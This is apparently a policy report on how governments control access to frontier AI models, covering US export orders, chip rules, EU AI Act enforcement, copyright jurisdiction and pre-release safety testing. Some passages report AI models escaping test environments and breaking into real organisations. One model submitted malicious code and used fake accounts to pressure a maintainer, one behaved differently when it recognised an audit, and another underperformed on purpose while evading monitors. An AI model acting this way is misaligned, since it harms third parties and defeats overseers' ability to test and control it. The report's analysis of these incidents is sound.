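The government limited the next major release without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. The executive order of 2 June had promised that early access for the government would be voluntary. But at the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers stay out of the arrangement. Developers also have a strong reason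 to take part because they have seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days.

The administration completed its framework for testing new models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

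In November BIS formally deleted the category for AI model weights from its control list. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. BIS can still restrict models by sending letters to individual companies, but a foreign customer can no longer look up a published rule to see which models the government might withdraw. Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which BIS would use the list's existing temporary category for new technologies to publish the technical features that concern it.

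The June order appears to be the only time so far that the US government has used export controls to take a working model off the market.

### The kill-switch argument

European politicians had worried about an American "kill switch" well before June, mostly in connection with cloud services. After the order, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that "the Anthropic kill switch shows that tech sovereignty was never abstract". In Washington, the phrase can instead refer to shutting down dangerous models, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a startup.

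The European argument has four premises, which are not equally strong: market states depend on American AI, US law lets the US government cut them off, the government is willing to do it, and users could not replace what they lost quickly enough. If all four are true, a market state should reduce its dependence before a crisis. Several European governments have accepted this conclusion and are paying for their own models and data centres.

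The June order did limited damage to most users because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it in that time, though Legion said it had. The episode shows how fast a cut-off can happen, but gives little indication of how much harm losing a long-established model would do.

Europe's dependence on the United States also extends beyond models. A European AI service may run on American chips, software and updates, as Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*. The US government could withhold those too, which weakens the case for buying a European model as the remedy for dependence.

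The legal theory behind the June order might fail in court, but that did not protect users, because Anthropic complied within hours and the order ended before a judge could rule.

The government has a stronger legal basis when it sanctions a named target. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Khan reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had disconnected him. It corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service altogether.

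Even a proposal to cut off a company's access can do serious harm. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting a Swiss bank, MBaer, off from the American financial system. The next day the bank, which was already fighting a Swiss order revoking its licence, dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

American cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers. Microsoft, for example, keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop serving them, and has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Chavez concludes that such measures can slow a cut-off but cannot prevent one.

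**Willingness.** Nick Reiners disputes this premise in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. He sees the June order as a hurried reaction to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

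Cutting customers off also drives them to competitors. The administration accepted this reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed chip controls on China partly to avoid handing the market to Huawei. Chavez, too, sees the June order as a general product withdrawal rather than an attack on any country.

Reiners is persuasive about a long cut-off of all American AI, which would cost American companies a great deal of revenue and might permanently lose them the European market. The losses are much smaller when the government sanctions one court or bank, or withholds the newest model from other countries for a few months. In early July the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Reiners himself reports that the European Union asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models when it joined a US-led supply-chain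 alliance in June, but received no guarantee.

A state's motive for cutting off access also matters less to users than to diplomats. A hospital that loses a model because of a dispute over a jailbreak is no better off than one that loses it because its government has quarrelled with the White House.

Most people who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening. Both are American, so they would not help in a wider US cut-off. The main alternatives would then be open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Reiners considers Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American models in performance and much cheaper to run. Organisations that download the weights in advance can keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government does, provided they have the computers to run them.

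Substitutes are scarcer for the most demanding work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model's withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Regulated businesses also need time to change models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to customers, restrictions on data and validation procedures before sending work to a replacement. A bank may need weeks for these checks, which individual users don't have to make.

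The kill-switch argument is therefore most convincing about sudden losses that affect a single model or a named organisation, which have already happened, and much less convincing as a forecast that the United States will cut off a whole continent's access to American AI. A market state can prepare for the smaller, more likely losses fairly cheaply by making sure that important services can run on a second model from a different home state.

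### Chips in overseas data centres

The United States can also restrict foreign developers' access to the computers they use to train and run their models. It has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from getting around the limits this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

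The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, knowing that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore can't escape the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore.

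Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold exempts small customers but covers any cluster big enough to train a frontier model. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. Operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

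This approach is legally sounder than the June order. Export law plainly covers the chips, so BIS can make their export depend on who will use them without having to show that a remote user receives an export. Morrison Foerster, though, considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past arrangements open to challenge.

This rule does not bar anyone from using a chatbot because of nationality, but it can still affect users gradually. A Chinese developer with less computing power may release new models later, limit free use or charge more, and a student in Jakarta who relies on its app would have no way of knowing why.

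The rule may also affect people who never use Chinese AI. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in São Paulo without a licence, which makes it harder for Brazil to depend less on American providers.

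### China's controls on its own developers

China, the other main home state, has similar legal powers. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when controlled items cross the border and also when a Chinese citizen or company supplies them to a foreigner, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to transfer abroad. In August 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content based on users' data. ByteDance was then negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, and the change gave the government a say over whether the deal could include TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

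China has used its power mainly to keep people and companies under its control. It barred Manus's founders from leaving the country and made Meta undo its purchase of the company. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. China does not appear to have ordered a developer to withdraw a model from foreign users, and it has let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. One likely reason is that these releases win foreign users for Chinese technology with little downside for the state.

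This policy could change, and the effect on foreign users would depend on how they use Chinese models. Someone who relies on DeepSeek's app is as exposed to a Chinese order as a Fable 5 user was to an American one. A company that has already downloaded the weights could keep running its copy but would stop receiving new versions. Its model would gradually become outdated, which is a serious problem for defending a network against new attacks, though perhaps not for translating documents.

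### Companies' own restrictions

Developers also cut off users without a government order. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the countries they serve, and none of these lists includes mainland China. OpenAI started blocking software connections from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. These restrictions depend mainly on where users appear to be, which companies judge from internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details. Many people in China get around the restrictions with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, but they risk losing their accounts.

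In September 2025 Anthropic added a rule barring organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions such as China from using its models, wherever those organisations operate. The rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to train competing models. Fourteen months later, the US government applied a similar test to rented chips, based on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

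Restricting access by company ownership affects different people than restricting it by nationality. Under the June 2026 order, a Chinese citizen living in Berlin could not have used Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans. Under Anthropic's own policy, she can use it with a personal account or through a German-owned company she works for, but not through a German subsidiary of a Chinese company. The subsidiary's German employees can't use it at work either.

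The policy can also affect customers with no link to China. ByteDance's programming assistant Trae, which a Singapore company offers outside China, stopped providing Anthropic's models in November 2025, and its users had to choose another model or tool.

Companies can restrict access for their own reasons. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service without an order from the US government. Someone can challenge the legal basis of a government order, as Legion tried to do, but a customer that objects to a developer's decision can usually rely only on its contract. The standard terms of most AI services let the provider change or withdraw a model.

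## How far a country can regulate an AI company based abroad

A country can't command a foreign developer's headquarters, but it can set conditions on what the developer offers to people in that country. The usual model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers a company with no European office if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Prices in euros or a Portuguese version of a website would suggest that the company is seeking customers in the EU, but the website merely being accessible from Lisbon is not enough.

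Other laws base a company's duties on how many local users it has. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, and the number of daily users in South Korea is one of the criteria. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

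### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, even for free.

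The EU's AI Act goes further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, than for the models themselves. It covers foreign companies if someone in the EU uses their system's output. A firm in Bangalore that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich therefore falls under the Act, even if the software never runs in Europe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission announcement, adds that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations.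 That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the European rules cover more models.

Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers regulators on the developer's behalf (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless their models pose systemic risks.

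A representative gives the regulator a contact in Europe but few assets to seize, because the fines fall on the developer and the representative may be a small firm that holds only documents. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to enforcement because they have Irish subsidiaries and many paying customers in the EU.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). A developer therefore can't get a more lenient national regulator for these rules by choosing where in Europe to open its office.

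The European Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can request access through an API or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. An implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of that access.

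Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it from the market. These are formally requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

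Withdrawal is effective against a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can block European accounts within hours. It is much less effective against an open-weight model, which people may already have downloaded.

The AI Office also needs enough experts to check what developers tell it. Before its powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In November, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

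### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers around the end of August 2026, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. According to Stan, most were about safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the questions came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI labs. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had reported that one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

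On 11 September the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

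OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

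On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

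Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be more convincing for a model already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that the developer's duties begin before release. Its guidelines support this view because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but they don't bind the courts.

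If the companies win this argument, the AI Act will offer little protection against accidents in an American laboratory, even if they harm Europeans. Voluntary testing by government institutes would then be one of the few ways a market state could examine a model before its release.

### How a European office decides who supervises

National authorities enforce the GDPR. Under its "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings all of them together, settles disputes.

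A company with no establishment in the EU doesn't benefit from this rule, so every national authority can act against it separately. Appointing a representative doesn't change this, and renting a nominal office doesn't either, because the Board took the view in February 2024 that a main establishment must itself decide how the company uses personal data and have the power to carry out those decisions.

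In March 2023, when OpenAI had no office in the EU, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had failed to notify the regulator of a data breach and had lacked adequate age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

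OpenAI established itself in Ireland in February 2024. Italy's Garante could still punish earlier conduct, but it sent the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which became responsible for any violations that continued after that. Other countries' authorities can now act alone only in limited circumstances, such as an urgent need for temporary measures.

OpenAI appealed the fine, and the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Italy therefore got its most useful result from the 2023 order, which changed the product within a month and didn't require collecting money from a company in California.

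### DeepSeek and companies with no local presence

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no office in Europe or South Korea when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The authorities there could not search its premises or seize its bank accounts, and they tried three approaches.

**Italy.** On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The argument was weak because people in Italy had been downloading its app and the GDPR doesn't require a local office. On 30 January the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data.

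By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people could still open the website. The Garante has not announced that it has lifted its order. DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with Italy's consumer protection authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over the company's warnings about false answers. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

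DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it.

In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting their consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The data included the prompts users typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. Downloads resumed in South Korea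 on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

**Germany.** In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China comply with European law, stop them, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

Such a report obliges an app store to examine the complaint and decide what to do, but does not require it to remove the app. Neither Apple nor Google has announced a removal. Both have offices and revenue in Europe, so regulators have more power over them than over DeepSeek. But removing the app from a store doesn't block the website or stop people from running DeepSeek's open-weight models on other companies' servers.

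DeepSeek conceded the most to South Korea, probably because it was willing to negotiate to keep its Korean users. A company that doesn't need local customers is much harder to influence. Clearview AI, a New York company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs online and sells access mainly to police forces. The data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says it has no customers or offices in the EU and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. It has not paid the fines, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

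A government has much firmer control over its own purchases and equipment. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 without needing the company's cooperation.

### Copyright when the training took place abroad

Copyright is territorial, so copying a photograph in Virginia falls under American law even if a British agency owns the rights. Where a model is trained therefore matters in copyright lawsuits against AI developers.

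In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Stability AI is a London company, so the court had jurisdiction over it. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and it dropped its main claim about training during the trial in June 2025.

Getty also made an argument that didn't depend on where the copying happened. British law forbids importing an article that is an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty argued that the trained model was one. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, as a model is, but ruled that Stable Diffusion's model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about watermarks in some generated images.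 It has permission to appeal on the copyright point and is also suing Stability AI in California.

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court took a different view, holding that OpenAI's models contained memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying, as did reproducing the lyrics for users. OpenAI disputed the ruling. If other courts adopt the Munich approach, developers will gain less by training in a country with permissive copyright rules, because the model itself could infringe copyright wherever they offer it.

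ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, accusing the company of training ChatGPT on ANI's articles and attributing invented stories to the agency. OpenAI replied that an Indian court could not hear the case because the company had no office or servers in India and had done its training elsewhere. It added that American law required it to preserve its training data because of lawsuits there, so it could not obey an Indian order to delete ANI's material.

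In ANI's copyright suit against OpenAI, both experts whom the Delhi court appointed to advise it concluded that it had jurisdiction. ChatGPT is available in India, and Indian copyright law allows owners to sue where they do business. Even if the court has jurisdiction, ANI would still need to show that copying abroad, or ChatGPT's answers in India, broke Indian law. By early 2026 the court had heard months of argument but had not ruled.

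Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating the sale of models instead of their training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that developers who sell models in the EU should have a policy for respecting European copyright law, wherever they train those models. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that developers pay royalties out of the revenue from their AI products. Such a rule would not depend on where the servers are, though India would still have to collect the royalties.

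### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Few countries have used their lawmaking power as the EU has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Britain.

Five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and proposals adopted or published by 30 July 2026. They looked for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They read the original texts, used AI models to help extract many of the provisions, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that, to distinguish jurisdictions without a rule from those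 nobody had examined.

The results show much activity and little legal force:

| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
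| Share of binding instruments that don't define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | None |

Most of the duties fall on organisations that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, which local regulators already supervised. Prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A country might therefore punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake but not require the developer to prevent its model from producing one. Almost all bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings.

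These counts don't measure how well each country protects its people, since one strict law can matter more than ten guidelines. The sample also overlaps somewhat because it lists France and Germany separately from the EU, whose AI Act applies in both. The sample includes Britain because Schwab and colleagues found no developer headquartered there that had trained a frontier model, which means treating London-based Google DeepMind as an American company. The study leaves out defence and national security rules, many of which are secret.

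The finding about evaluation duties still holds. Most of these countries could pass a law like the AI Act. They may have chosen not to because they doubt a developer in California would obey it, or because they would rather attract AI investment than put conditions on it.

### The Brussels effect

The size of the EU's market gives its supporters reason to think it can regulate foreign AI companies where smaller markets can't. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set global standards by regulating its own market. A company that needs European customers, and finds it cheaper to make one product than two, will follow European rules everywhere. If this works for AI, the location of a developer's headquarters should matter little to the EU.

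Whether AI companies follow EU rules worldwide depends largely on whether they can cheaply treat Europe differently. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. The first is that AI compliance is easy to divide between markets. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would follow it worldwide.

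Each view fits some of the rules. Users everywhere benefit from the tests a developer runs and the safeguards it builds into a model during training, and from any report it publishes, but not from confidential documents it prepares for the AI Office. Developers can also filter requests differently in each country without changing the model.

American state laws offer some evidence that standards are converging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU's code, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them call for companies to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. But CSIS also finds that only the modest state bills became law, and these mirrored what companies were already doing. The similarities may therefore result as much from industry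 practice as from EU influence. The EU's rules still cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

Companies can respond to strict rules by delaying a product in Europe or withholding it. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months after launching it in most other countries. Apple delayed its AI features there by about five months, until spring 2025. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation, and the following year it still excluded European companies from the licence for such models. Most of these products eventually arrived, which suggests that Europe is too valuable a market to abandon. But a delay of several months is a security risk when a new model can find security flaws that older ones miss, because attackers elsewhere may have it before European defenders do.

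The United States has also used trade policy to discourage foreign regulation of its technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies in retaliation for EU rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. In September 2026 the administration launched its "Carolina Principles", which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, as Stan reports.

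For such reasons, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (summarised by Schwab and colleagues) thinks European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI. The EU has given his view some support by postponing parts of the AI Act, including duties for many high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027. But the Commission has kept enforcing its digital rules despite American threats. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its competition rules for digital platforms, and that December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned, though it has not yet fined anyone under them.

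The Brussels effect plausibly explains what developers will do to keep selling in Europe, particularly when a rule costs them little. It is a much weaker reason to disregard where a company is based, because the EU's main threat is to exclude the company from its market, which would also deprive Europeans of the product. Countries with smaller markets have even less leverage. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the twenty-jurisdiction study, but a frontier developer could leave either market and lose little revenue.

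## Which governments get to test a model before release

The European Union has more legal power over frontier developers than Britain does. Yet Britain tested several frontier models before their release in 2026, while the EU is not publicly known to have tested any. Legal power lets a government make demands of a developer and punish it for refusing, but to test a model, the government also needs timely access from the developer and staff who know what to look for.

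Early access matters most for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A government that tests such a model first can repair its own systems before attackers get a similar model.

### Degrees of access

What evaluators can find out depends on how much of the model they can reach:

| What the evaluator has | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer measured and chose to disclose |
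| Ordinary use | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
| Use with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Early versions | How dangerous a model is while the developer can still change or delay it |
| Internal records | What happened during training and in the developer's own tests |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after retraining |

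In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model could also reach the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, which AISI (2026) describes as an attempted supply-chain attack, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. But the incident gives developers a reason to limit how many institutes receive a model without safeguards, because each institute has to be able to contain the model.

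As models get better at recognising tests, evaluators have a greater need for access to the models' internal activity. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read this activity to see whether Mythos 5.2 treated its safety audits as tests. They found that it did, and that this shaped a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed as a result. An outside tester who sees only the model's answers could miss the problem. OpenAI found a related weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

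Any government can have the deepest kind of access to an open-weight model, but usually only from the day of release. It can then examine a DeepSeek model's weights on its own computers, as can everyone else, including attackers.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, in April 2026. It decided against general release because the model was so capable, and instead used it in a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's first members were 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

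AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its results about a week after the announcement. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Most European governments had far less information about the model. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The talks had given it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. British banks were closer to getting the model than the German agency was. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's regional head said in mid-April that UK financial institutions would have it within a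 week.

Anthropic appears to have made these choices itself. No British law required it to give AISI the model, and nobody has reported a US order at that stage to keep it from Europeans.

Anthropic later invited ENISA to join Glasswing, but withdrew the offer in June after the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some existing members kept access to Mythos Preview, including two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* attributes the pattern of access both to the export rule and to Anthropic's own discretion, two explanations that are hard to reconcile.

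There is no report that the order also covered the Preview. If it did not, Anthropic was probably free to give ENISA that older model. But Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. It had found Mythos 5 only modestly better than the Preview at cyber tasks, so the government could easily have extended the order to the Preview.

By July the order was no longer in effect and AISI was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get access until 10 September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic needed the US government's approval to give ENISA access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so ENISA received a model that was already one version old.

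### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider shift toward protectionism among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

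The British government played down the dispute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic did not explain its decision. AISI had published its embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 only a month earlier, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not linked the decision to those findings. Retaliation also seems unlikely because the two organisations later published separate analyses of the incident on the same day in October.

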